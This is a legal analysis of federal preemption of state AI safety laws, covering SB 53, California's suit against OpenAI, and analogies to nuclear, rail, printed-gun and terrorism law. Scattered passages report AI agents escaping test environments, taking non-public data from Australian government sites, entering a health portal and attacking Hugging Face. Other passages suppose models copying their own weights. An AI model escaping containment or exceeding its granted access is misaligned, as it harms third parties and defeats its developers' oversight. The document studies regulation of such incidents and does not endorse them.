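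What a company must prove to block a state law on loss of control depends on how the judge classifies the law. If the judge sees it as ordinary public safety, the company must identify a federal foreign policy and show that the state law clearly interferes with it. If the judge sees a state conducting its own foreign policy, the company may not need to identify any federal policy. The footnote separates traditional state responsibilities from foreign policy, not safety from national security. A runaway agent that shuts down an American power grid could threaten national security under several of the statutory definitions, but a state law meant to prevent this would express no view about any foreign country. A company that proves loss of control is a national-security matter must therefore still prove that the state law intrudes on foreign relations.

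Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas. She noted that the Court had not relied on *Zschernig* since deciding it, and said she would not revive it for a law that judged no foreign government and only required disclosure. She would have limited foreign-affairs preemption to cases in which the president, with legal authority, "has spoken clearly to the issue at hand". Of the justices who decided the case, only Thomas was still serving in 2026.

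### Looking behind the label

Legislators can call almost anything consumer protection, so judges look for a law's real purpose. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a California law that gave heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers. California defended the law as insurance regulation, a traditional state responsibility. A three-judge panel eventually upheld it because they found no clear federal policy against it, but eleven judges reheard the case and unanimously struck the law down without requiring such a policy. They found that its real purpose was to help people harmed by events abroad, and that by using the word "genocide" California had passed judgment on the Ottoman Empire and, in effect, on Turkey.

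*Movsesian* turned Souter's footnote into a two-part test. To show that a state law is preempted, a challenger must prove both that the law has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility and that it intrudes on the federal foreign-affairs power with more than an incidental effect.

Foreign anger alone does not satisfy the test. In *Gingery v. City of Glendale* (2016), the same court let a California city keep a monument to the "comfort women" whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery, despite objections from Japan. Local governments have long put up memorials, and this one had at most an incidental effect on foreign relations.

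Montana's 2023 TikTok ban is the clearest recent example of a legal label that failed in court. The legislature placed the ban among the state's consumer-protection laws and set a $10,000 penalty for each time a user opened the app or a store offered it. Judge Donald Molloy of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana blocked the law a month before it would have taken effect. His opinion in *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023) lists the evidence against the label. The law's preamble referred to "international espionage," and the ban would lapse if TikTok's Chinese owner sold the app to an acceptable buyer. Attorney General Austin Knudsen told legislators that China was using TikTok "as an initial salvo" in a war with the United States. The legislature also passed a general data-privacy law in the same session, which made it hard to believe that it needed a ban on one app to protect Montanans'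 data.

Molloy concluded that the ban failed both parts of the *Movsesian* test. Conley (2024), in *TikTok v. Montana*, lists two further foreign-affairs grounds in the ruling. The ban conflicted with the Defense Production Act, which authorizes federal officials to review foreign investments, and it burdened foreign commerce. Molloy also found that the ban probably violated the First Amendment, which would have been enough on its own to block it.

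During the hearing, Montana's lawyers asked Judge Molloy to compare the ban with a state law against terrorism. He replied that such a law would actually protect residents from violence, and that terrorism is not by definition "a foreign concern beyond the reach of state law". His reasoning applies even more strongly to an escaped AI system, because an escape usually involves no foreign actor.

But Molloy also wrote that the ban's actual purpose was to stop "a perceived national security threat", and that this could not count as an important state interest. He cited *Hines* for the idea that only the federal government may regulate national security. This is probably the most helpful passage in any judicial opinion for a company that wants the national-security label to decide its case. The passage is hard to defend, though, because Black was writing in *Hines* about the narrower subject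 of dealings with foreign governments. If a threat to national security were enough to exclude the states, they could not punish terrorism either, and Molloy had just explained why they can.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because it is a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts, although lawyers will cite it. Montana appealed, but the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal while TikTok challenged a newer federal law that required its Chinese owner to sell it. The Supreme Court upheld the federal law on 17 January 2025. The same day, the Congressional Research Service's *Montana's TikTok Ban Goes Before the Ninth Circuit* (2025) predicted that the questions about Montana's ban would probably become moot and go unanswered.

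The White House reached a conclusion similar to Molloy's in March 2026, when it told Congress that states should not regulate AI development because of its foreign-policy and security implications. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* replies that these implications are reasons why Congress can or should regulate AI, not why states cannot. The case law supports this reply, because in every modern case where a state lost, judges could point to a foreign country or foreign event that the state had singled out.

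### War powers and private contractors

Challengers have a separate argument based on defense, because the Constitution assigns war to Congress and the president. If loss of control counted as a defense matter in this sense, a court might hold that state tort law does not reach it. The Supreme Court came close to addressing that question in April 2026, in a case about a war zone.

In 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted Ahmad Nayeb, who was walking towards a Veterans Day race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Nayeb set off a suicide vest, killing 5 people and injuring 17. Hencely survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries. Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, under a programme that pushed contractors to hire Afghans. The Army found that Fluor's poor supervision was the main cause. Fluor had let Nayeb check out tools he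 did not need, which he used to make the bomb, and had failed to escort him off the base. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, the appeals court threw out the suit, holding that federal law bars tort claims against contractors who work under military command in combat. Fluor also argued that the Constitution's grant of war powers blocked the suit even without a statute. Six Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in 2026. Thomas wrote for the majority that a federal limit on state law must come from the Constitution or a valid act of Congress, and that the grant of war powers had never stopped courts from hearing war-related tort claims. He cited an 1804 case in which a navy captain owed damages for seizing a Danish ship on orders that exceeded the president's authority, and a 1943 decision that let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum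 milk prices against a dairy supplying soldiers at a military camp.

The main precedent on the other side was *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father alleged that he could not escape because the hatch opened outward and he could not push it against the water. The government's contract required that design. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect if the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. But if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the Court explained, a state can still require a safety feature, because the contractor can satisfy both. Thomas compared Fluor's duties to the air conditioner example because the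 Army had ordered Fluor to hire Afghans but had not ordered it to leave them unsupervised.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, thought the Constitution itself barred the suit. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, which would leave a jury judging officers' wartime decisions. Lawyers would also ask for sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* notes that the ruling also displaces the tests other appeals courts had used, and that Congress could change the result.

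*Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022) shows how much Congress can do with its war powers when it legislates. Le Roy Torres, an Army reservist, came home from Iraq with lungs damaged by exposure to burning waste, and Texas refused to give him the job he requested in place of his old one as a state trooper. States are normally immune from suits for damages in their own courts. The Court held by five votes to four that, when they joined the Union, states gave up that immunity for laws Congress passes to build and maintain the armed forces. In both this case and Hencely's, the justices looked to what Congress had enacted. Torres won because a statute protected returning soldiers, and Hencely could continue his suit because no statute blocked it.

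Alito's concern about secrets could still arise in an AI case if a laboratory lost control of a model during a classified test that the National Security Agency had designed. A state court hearing a negligence claim might need documents that the government would refuse to release and could ask the court to exclude as state secrets. That might end the case because of what the evidence contained, but it would not bar states from regulating loss of control.

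### What a president can do alone

In 1993 José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. A treaty required Texas police to tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they did not. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans in this position. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying that state courts would comply. Texas refused because Medellín had raised the treaty violation too late under state rules.

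The Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The treaties that might have made the international ruling binding were not self-executing, meaning that American judges could not enforce them without an act of Congress, and Congress had not passed one. The president could not replace that act with a memorandum, even though foreign relations were plainly at stake and he was trying to honour an American obligation. Chief Justice Roberts described *Garamendi* and similar cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents settle civil claims involving foreigners or foreign governments and Congress has long acquiesced.

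An earlier case limits the effect of informal policy statements on state law. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies, although Britain and other countries had protested against it for years and federal officials had sided with them. The Court reasoned that Congress had considered barring the method and had not done so, and that the officials' letters and court briefs lacked the force of law.

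President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be suing states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether federal rules override state laws.

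Trump's executive order does not itself displace any state law. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from a legal advocacy group, explains that an executive order can override state law only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to issue it. An agency likewise can preempt state law only if Congress has given it that power. Congress has given the president no general power over AI. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote days after Trump signed the order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

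Trump's lawyers could answer that the order asks courts to enforce limits that already exist, and that fairly describes the task force the Justice Department created on 9 January 2026. It has to win each case under doctrines such as the dormant Commerce Clause, and the order does not make any state law easier to strike down. The task force's first case concerned discrimination rather than loss of control. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, which regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. A June commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation counts the result as the task force's first win, because on the day the department joined, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. But the state had already consented to the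 pause. Colorado then replaced the Act in May before any judge had ruled on the merits, as Broadband Breakfast reports, so the suit changed the law without setting a precedent.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Trump had asked in the order for a more specific theory, that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers would force its developer to deceive customers in breach of federal law. EPIC replied on 31 July that the commission "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

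Even if the commission adopted its policy statement, the statement would have difficulty in court because it would lack the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the musician's suit over a drug label, the Food and Drug Administration had claimed in the preamble to a new rule that federal labelling decisions overrode state suits. The Supreme Court gave that claim no weight, partly because the agency had not given states or the public a chance to comment on it. The Federal Trade Commission has avoided that mistake by asking for comments. But Congress has long let states police the same unfair and deceptive practices as the commission, so overlap is normal. The deception theory would also barely apply to SB 53 or similar laws, since publishing a safety plan does not require a model to give false answers. By 29 November, neither the commission's theory nor the task force's work had led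 to a court ruling that a state AI law was preempted.

Trump's position is weaker in one respect than the federal government's was in *Garamendi*, where Souter observed that Congress had done nothing to show disapproval of the president's policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote weakens the argument that Congress quietly agrees with the president, though rejecting one proposal does not prove that Congress wants states to regulate.

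### SB 53 under these tests

A company challenging SB 53 would begin with *Garamendi*, since both cases concern California laws that force companies to disclose information. It would probably argue that the public safety label conceals a policy on a technology that governments treat as a source of military power, and cite the entry on weapons of mass destruction. It could add that SB 53 sits in the Business and Professions Code, and that placing Montana's ban among consumer laws did not protect it in court.

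The comparison is weak. The 1999 law covered old policies sold on another continent, while SB 53 covers the current conduct of AI developers, most of them in California. It applies equally to American and foreign developers, makes no accusation against any government, and would apply in the same way if a company's owner moved to another country. In *Garamendi*, Souter contrasted the insurance law with general state laws that protect investors from fraud. A law requiring a developer to publish its safety plan and follow it is much closer to those general laws. The developer's challenge would therefore probably fail the first part of the *Movsesian* test, and it would also fail the second unless the company could show more than an incidental effect on foreign relations.

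The company would then need to show a conflict with federal foreign policy, and its best candidate is the accord that Trump reached with six AI companies in September 2026. Its lawyers could argue that the president chose a voluntary approach to AI, while California's SB 53 imposes fines. But the voluntary scheme in *Garamendi* was part of agreements with foreign governments, and the September accord is a promise by American companies about their own laboratories. A president who relied on it to cancel a state law would be regulating domestic industry by himself, which the Court refused to let President Truman do during the Korean War. The March framework has the same weakness, since it only asks Congress to pass a law.

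In 2020 a federal judge in Sacramento rejected a similar attempt. The first Trump administration had sued California in 2019 over the link between its carbon-permit trading system and Quebec's, arguing among other things that the link interfered with the president's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement. The judge held that the government had not shown a clear enough conflict with its foreign policy, even though California had signed an agreement with a foreign province, which it has not done over SB 53.

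SB 53's weapons entry is the most vulnerable to a foreign-affairs challenge, because preventing the spread of nuclear and biological weapons has long been a federal concern with its own treaties. But SB 53 requires a company to say how it will keep its model from helping someone build a weapon. It does not control exports or decide which countries may have a technology. A state law that set technical rules about what models may reveal on these subjects would be much more vulnerable, especially if the federal government had classified the subject.

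### People v. OpenAI under these tests

OpenAI would find it even harder to use these arguments against Attorney General Bonta's suit. California passed its main nuisance statute in 1872 and applies its Unfair Competition Law to every kind of business, so neither law singles out a country, a technology or a model. Both are neutral laws of general application, which the Ninth Circuit said the Armenian claimants' heirs did not have.

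Officials' statements can also count as evidence of purpose. Knudsen told Montana's legislators about a coming war, and Molloy quoted him. Bonta told reporters that OpenAI's responsibilities were like those of car and toy makers. A state attorney general who wants to keep a loss-of-control case in state court has a good legal reason to talk to the press about careless testing and not about China.

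OpenAI might invoke *Boyle* because it does work for the Defense Department. After *Hencely*, a general connection with defense is not enough, and OpenAI would have to show that the government directed the conduct in dispute. Nobody has suggested that officials approved the faulty containment in July or told OpenAI to keep testing after an alarm. The argument would be stronger if a federal agency had specified a test in detail, including the network on which it ran, and OpenAI had followed the specification.

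Bonta's requested remedy could cause more difficulty than his claims. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop testing its models' hacking skills without safeguards, and the National Security Agency needed those tests, the order would interfere with federal work. The judge could avoid this by exempting tests that a federal agency requires.

OpenAI's best precedent is a climate case, *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021). New York City sued five oil companies for nuisance over global warming, and a federal appeals court held that state law could not apply. Greenhouse gases from everywhere mix in the atmosphere, so the city was in effect asking to regulate emissions around the world, including in countries with their own policies. Colorado's supreme court rejected that reasoning in 2025 and let a similar suit proceed. The climate cases are a poor match for the July incident because OpenAI's testing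 happened in one company's systems and the harm is traceable to particular agents. They would fit better if a state based its claim on the risk that AI will someday harm people everywhere.

### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents took non-public data from Australian government websites, and an agent entered a government health portal. Of the known escapes, this one best fits the narrow definition of national security because it involved U.S. relations with another government. It shows why meeting that definition does not by itself exclude the states.

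If California sought penalties over the portal, its judge would decide whether OpenAI tested its agents carelessly or described its security falsely. The judge would not have to assess how well Australia protects its citizens' data, so the case would avoid the kind of inquiry into a foreign government that troubled the Court in *Zschernig*. Punishing a business for what it did at home is a traditional state responsibility. OpenAI could object that the victims were not Californians, but a state can penalise local conduct that has effects elsewhere, and the company's headquarters and staff are in California.

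The answer could change if the United States and Australia settled the matter themselves. Presidents have long settled claims with other countries by executive agreement. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran and send them to an international tribunal as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. If the United States agreed to compensate Australia and Australia agreed that nobody would sue OpenAI, a court could well hold that California's claim over the portal had to yield, though not its claims over Hugging Face. That result is uncertain because the Court deliberately kept its opinion in *Dames & Moore* narrow, and a state suing for penalties under its own law is not a private claimant.

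If the portal had belonged to China's government, American diplomats might have asked a state to delay its case while they dealt with Beijing, and a judge would have been more sympathetic. But *Barclays* suggests that the request alone would not defeat the state's claim, and that the State Department's concern would have to appear in an agreement, a treaty or a statute.

### A hypothetical agreement with China on AI incidents

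The talks the United States and China announced in September 2026 created no binding duties. Suppose they produce an agreement under which each government promises to tell the other quickly and confidentially when an AI system escapes and might reach the other country. American laboratories would report escapes to a federal office. The effect on state reporting laws would depend mostly on the agreement's legal form.

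| Form of the agreement | Likely effect on a state's reporting law |
|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty with the Senate's consent | Displaces conflicting state law |
| Treaty that needs a statute to carry it out | None until Congress passes the statute |
| Executive agreement with a clause barring state reporting duties | Displaces them if the president has the power to make such a clause, which is disputed |
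| Executive agreement with no clause about state law | Depends on how clearly the state law interferes |
| Joint statement or continuing dialogue | None |

The third row is the hardest. Souter wrote that valid executive agreements can preempt state law as treaties do, and that an express clause would have made *Garamendi* straightforward. Even Ginsburg accepted that a clear enough agreement might override a state disclosure law. But the agreements the Court has enforced this way settled claims from past events, as Roberts emphasised in *Medellín*. An agreement on how American companies must report future accidents would be new. If a president could displace state safety law by this route, an agreement with Beijing could give him what Congress had refused to enact. A court would probably look for some sign that Congress approved.

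An agreement with no clause about states would raise the question that Souter answered against California in 2003. Suppose the federal office persuaded laboratories to report voluntarily by promising never to fine them over what they disclosed. Laboratories might disclose less if they also had to report the same facts to California, whose attorney general can seek penalties. The president could argue that California was obstructing his chosen method, even if it shared his aim. Without a federal statute, this is the best argument a federal lawyer could make against a state reporting law.

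California would have a stronger argument than it had in Garamendi, the insurance case. Its interest is the safety of people who live near the laboratories and use the systems they could damage, and under footnote 11 of Garamendi, a strong and traditional state interest requires a clearer conflict before state law must yield. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which reduces the risk that the state would publish something the United States had promised China to keep secret. A company could usually report to both governments, so California would probably keep its reporting duty but might have to give up a particular requirement, such as publishing details that the agreement made confidential.

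If Congress did pass a law to carry out a treaty, courts would still consider the states' authority when interpreting it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a Pennsylvania woman under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading irritating chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court threw out her convictions because it would not assume, without a clear statement, that Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover an ordinary local assault. A law implementing an agreement on AI incidents would probably reach an AI escape that crossed a border. Whether it also displaced state rules for an escape that harmed only Americans would depend on how clearly Congress had said so.

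## Hazards already treated as both: nuclear power, rail cargo, printed guns and terrorism

Congress has often legislated on hazards that threaten both public safety and national security, and it has seldom given either the federal government or the states sole authority over them. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of new technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* and found that Congress rarely displaces the states from an entire policy area and normally replaces the state laws it removes with a federal rule. Authority over these hazards has depended on the purpose of a state law, the remedy it offers, the location of the hazard, or an official's finding about a particular event.

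| Dividing line | Example | Federal side | State side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nuclear power plants | Radiation safety | Cost, land use and the need for power |
| Remedy | Radiation injuries | Licences, inspections and fines | Damages for victims |
| Location | Uranium, rail cargo and gun files | Ore once it leaves the ground, national rail traffic, exports | Mining on private land, essentially local rail hazards, guns within the state |
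| Official finding | Terrorist attacks | A federal court, and a cap on what some companies pay | Most of the rules on who is at fault |

### Nuclear power and the purpose of a state law

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the business under federal licences. In 1959 Congress allowed states to take over the regulation of less dangerous radioactive materials. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose regulatory work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept the rest, including any quantity of plutonium large enough to form a critical mass. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the commission had told Congress that the technical questions were so complex that no state was likely to be ready for them in the foreseeable future. Opponents of state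 AI laws now make the same argument about frontier models.

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Utilities challenged the moratorium. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), better known as *Pacific Gas*, the Supreme Court held that the federal government had complete control of nuclear safety, while states kept their traditional authority over economic questions such as rates, land use and whether the state needed another power plant. A moratorium based on fear of radiation would therefore have been invalid. But California said its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close or become far more expensive than planned.

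The Court accepted this explanation without investigating individual legislators' motives. It added that a state could stop new plants anyway by finding them uneconomic one at a time. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result and would have let a state refuse nuclear plants even for safety reasons. The United States still has no permanent repository for the waste.

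*Pacific Gas* shows that states could lose the power to regulate loss of control even if a court classifies it as a matter of public safety. Radiation clearly threatens public health, yet Congress reserved the regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government. If Congress did the same for frontier models, SB 53 would probably be preempted, because California's legislators justified it as a public-safety law. A state could still refuse to connect a data centre to the electricity grid until its owner proved that it could pay for the damage from an AI escape, since that is a financial condition. Such a rule might slow a laboratory more than SB 53 does while doing less to keep its agents inside a test environment.

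Careful drafting can also help a state law stay on the permitted side of this line, and judges disagree about how far to look behind a legislature's stated reasons. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company wanted to mine what SCOTUSblog describes as the largest uranium deposit in the United States, but Virginia had banned uranium mining since the 1980s. Everyone agreed that states regulate mining on private land, but only the NRC may regulate the safety of the next steps, milling the ore and storing the radioactive waste (tailings). The company argued that Virginia's true motive was fear of those later steps.

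Virginia won 6–3, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Gorsuch, with two colleagues, wrote that field preemption generally depends on what a state did, not why it did it, and warned judges against searching for legislators' hidden intentions. Justice Ginsburg, also with two colleagues, thought the federal act did not cover private mining, whatever the state's reasons, so she saw no need for Gorsuch's longer discussion of motive. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with Justices Breyer and Alito, objected that a state should not be able to use its power over mining to regulate nuclear safety indirectly. Hammond (2019) concluded in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* that the role of purpose remained unsettled.

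Judges have been less willing to accept a state's stated purpose when foreign policy is involved. Montana called its TikTok ban consumer protection, but a federal judge rejected that label, citing the legislators' own words. A state would therefore have more freedom to choose its justification under a federal AI statute modelled on the nuclear one than in a dispute over foreign affairs.

*Virginia Uranium* also depended on location, because the NRC's authority begins only after ore's "removal from its place of deposit in nature". Virginia could therefore ban mining, which prevented every later stage. By contrast, a state that could regulate only the deployment of AI models would have no power over the training and testing in which the known escapes happened. The nearest equivalent to Virginia's mine is probably the data centre, since states control land use and much of the electricity supply.

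### Karen Silkwood and the remedy

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel under a federal licence. Monitors detected contamination on her on three consecutive days in November 1974. A company squad then found plutonium in her apartment, and many of her belongings were too contaminated to keep. She died in an unrelated car accident on 13 November.

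Silkwood's father sued Kerr-McGee under Oklahoma tort law. Nobody established how the plutonium had left the plant, but the jury rejected the company's claim that Silkwood had taken it to embarrass her employer. Federal investigators had found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury nonetheless awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for property damage and $10 million in punitive damages. An appeals court threw out everything except the $5,000. It held that workers' compensation law covered the personal injury, and that a state could not punish a company for its handling of radiation, which only the federal government could regulate.

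The Supreme Court voted five to four to revive the claim for punitive damages. Justice Byron White reasoned that Congress had given injured people no federal remedy, and he found it hard to believe that it had taken away their state remedies without saying so. He admitted that state damages fit poorly with exclusive federal regulation, but concluded that Congress had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was between them". Federal law would displace an award only if the award conflicted irreconcilably with federal standards or frustrated the aims of the federal statute. The dissenters thought it absurd that a state considered too inexpert to write safety rules could let a jury punish a company for violating the jury's own idea of those rules. The appeals court then ordered a new trial on punitive damages, and Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million in 1986.

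Applied to AI, this division would preserve private victims' right to sue. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence under a federal licensing system, and OpenAI would not automatically be protected because it had followed every federal rule. The Court also let a nuclear technician in North Carolina sue her employer under state law over its treatment of her after she reported safety violations (*English v. General Electric*, 1990). States could therefore probably keep protecting whistleblowers at AI laboratories.

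California's suit against OpenAI would fare worse. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which comes close to the direct safety regulation that *Silkwood* left to the federal government. His claim that OpenAI misled the public about its security would have a better chance because it sets no safety standard. The result is perverse for the July attack, because the company whose claim would be safest from preemption lost mostly money and data, for which negligence law gives little compensation.

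*Silkwood* also bears on Gabriel Weil's proposal to use punitive damages against the risk of an AI catastrophe. White did not decide whether an award could be so large that it conflicted with the NRC's policy of not putting its licensees out of business. The $9.9 billion award in the earlier example would raise that question.

Congress had already dealt with ruinous verdicts in another way. In the 1950s, companies considering nuclear power feared that a single accident would bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Reactor operators could be required to carry up to $60 million in private financial protection, and the government would cover the next $500 million. The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that every reactor owner must pay into if an accident at any plant exhausts that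 plant's insurance. The total available is now about $16 billion.

Such a pool would partly answer the objection that no AI developer could pay for a catastrophe, and it would give rival laboratories a financial reason to care about one another's containment. Reactor owners had such a reason, and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident they set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants. But more than 90 reactors share the nuclear risk, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Victims of the worst accidents would also have to ask Congress for compensation above the cap.

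### Hazardous cargo beside the Capitol

On 6 January 2005 a train crash in South Carolina released chlorine gas, and nine people died. Trains carrying similar cargo ran within blocks of the U.S. Capitol. Less than four weeks after the crash, the D.C. Council banned certain hazardous shipments, by rail or truck, within 2.2 miles of the Capitol for 90 days. The Council called the measure the Terrorism Prevention in Hazardous Materials Transportation Emergency Act, and wrote in its findings, which appear in the *Code of the District of Columbia*, that the federal government had not acted to protect "unique terrorist targets".

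The railroad CSX sued, with support from the federal departments of Transportation, Homeland Security and Justice. According to FreightWaves' *Judge refuses to block D.C. hazmat ban, CSX to appeal*, the trial judge, Emmet Sullivan, reasoned that Congress lets local governments protect their people where the federal government has not done so. Fifteen days later, a D.C. Circuit panel that included the future Chief Justice Roberts reversed his ruling in *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Williams* (2005).

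The panel applied section 20106 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, in which Congress calls for rail safety and security rules to be nationally uniform as far as practicable. A state may regulate rail safety until the Transportation Department covers the subject, and rail security until the Department of Homeland Security does. After that, a stricter state rule survives only if it is necessary to reduce an "essentially local" hazard, is compatible with federal law, and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

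Section 20106 is the clearest example of a security label that doesn't exclude the states. Congress added security to the section in 2002, in the same act that created the Department of Homeland Security, and left states as much authority over security as over safety. The label determines only which federal department can override them. A similar AI statute could assign misuse by foreign governments to one agency and accidental escapes to another, and let states regulate each until the responsible agency did.

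According to *Legal Issues Concerning State and Local Authority to Restrict the Transportation* (Tatelman, 2006), the panel found that the D.C. ban failed all three conditions. The danger was not essentially local, because nobody in the case had suggested that national standards were inadequate for the District's particular hazards. The ban was incompatible with a federal rule. And if other places copied it, their combined bans would "wreak havoc" with the national system of shipments.

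The incompatibility deserves more attention from AI legislators. The federal rule required railroads to write their own security plans and let each company choose how to protect its cargo, and the ban took away one of those choices. In a separate opinion in *CSX Trans, Inc. v. Williams*, Henderson, one of the three judges, thought the ban probably also violated the federal act on hazardous materials for the same reason. SB 53 likewise lets developers write their own plans. If a federal agency adopted such a rule for AI and a state then ordered laboratories to pause any test that set off an alarm, the state could lose in court because the federal rule had left that decision to the company. A federal rule that requires little of companies can therefore displace a good deal of state law.

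A draft decision before a third federal body, the Surface Transportation Board (2005), reached the same result. The board regulates the economics of railroads, and the draft treated the ban as an automatic violation of rail law, whatever its merits for safety or security. An AI statute that dealt only with competition or interstate services might also override state safety rules as a side effect.

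The court put the ban on hold but never issued a final ruling striking it down. According to the office of Rep. Norton, who represents the District in Congress, CSX agreed to reroute some trains and the District agreed not to enforce the ban. In 2007 Congress required railroads to analyse their routes for the most dangerous cargo. The same act added a clause to section 20106 protecting state-law suits for injury, death or property damage when a railroad breaks a federal standard or fails to follow "its own plan". The clause applies retroactively to 18 January 2002, when a derailment at Minot, North Dakota, released a cloud of ammonia over the town. Federal courts had dismissed some of the victims' suits before the act passed.

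That clause would be useful in an AI statute because it lets a company write its plan and then lets a jury hold the company to it. It would not help a victim whose losses were purely financial.

The exception for local hazards would hardly help a state prevent loss of control. If a chemical attack beside the Capitol was not an essentially local danger, an agent that can reach any computer on the internet is not one either. Tatelman also discusses *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long trucks partly because it pushed the danger into neighbouring states. Rerouting a chlorine train protects the people near the old route, but a state that drove AI testing across its border would not gain that protection, because agents could attack its hospitals from another state's data centre. A location rule could still leave states authority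 over physical facilities, including who may cut off a data centre's power in an emergency.

### Printed guns and the border

A printed gun is the closest of these hazards to a model's weights because it begins as a computer file. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted the files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, because foreigners could download them and the department licenses exports of technical data about weapons. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), an appeals court refused to block the department while the group's lawsuit continued, because it gave more weight to national defense and security than to the group's free-speech claim.

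The government changed its position in 2018, settled the case and agreed to let the files go online. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle to stop it, arguing that untraceable guns able to pass through metal detectors would endanger their residents. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the change, and in 2019 he set it aside because the State Department had not adequately explained why it no longer saw the danger it had described for years. Officials then moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, which still requires a licence to post ready-to-print ones. States also sued over that move, but in 2021 an appeals court held that Congress had barred judicial review of the decision.

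Since 2018, New Jersey law has made it a crime to distribute instructions for printing a gun to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed has challenged the law mainly as a restriction on speech.

For printed guns, the federal government controls exports and states control possession and distribution at home, but uploading a gun file makes it available abroad and in New Jersey at the same time. An AI model that copied its own weights could just as easily come under both authorities. A copy sent abroad might break export law, while a copy sent to another American company's server would normally fall under state law and the federal hacking statute. One escape could include both kinds of copying within minutes, giving a Commerce official and a state attorney general jurisdiction over different parts of it.

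In the Seattle case, the states were defending a federal national-security control against the federal government, the reverse of the usual preemption dispute. The administration had concluded that guns already common in shops gave foreign armies no special advantage. That may well have been right, but it did not address the states' concern about shootings at home. Export officials might similarly conclude that an AI model gives no rival an important advantage, even though the model remains prone to leaving its test environment. Commerce lifted its export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 without settling whether those models could escape. A state therefore has a good argument that ending a federal security control does not affect the state's own safety rules.

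Printed guns are a poorer comparison in another way. A person has to download the file, print the weapon and fire it, which is more like misusing a released model than like a model escaping. But the 100,000 downloads are relevant to both misuse and escape, since neither the federal government nor the states could get the files back.

### Terrorism and the official finding

After the attacks of September 2001, companies that made security equipment worried that a single failure could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002. The act lets a company ask the Department of Homeland Security to approve a product or service, such as a bomb detector or a team of guards. If a terrorist attack happens while the approved product or service is in use, suits against the seller go to federal court. The court generally still applies the liability rules of the state where the attack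 happened, according to the department's *Safety Act Legislation*.

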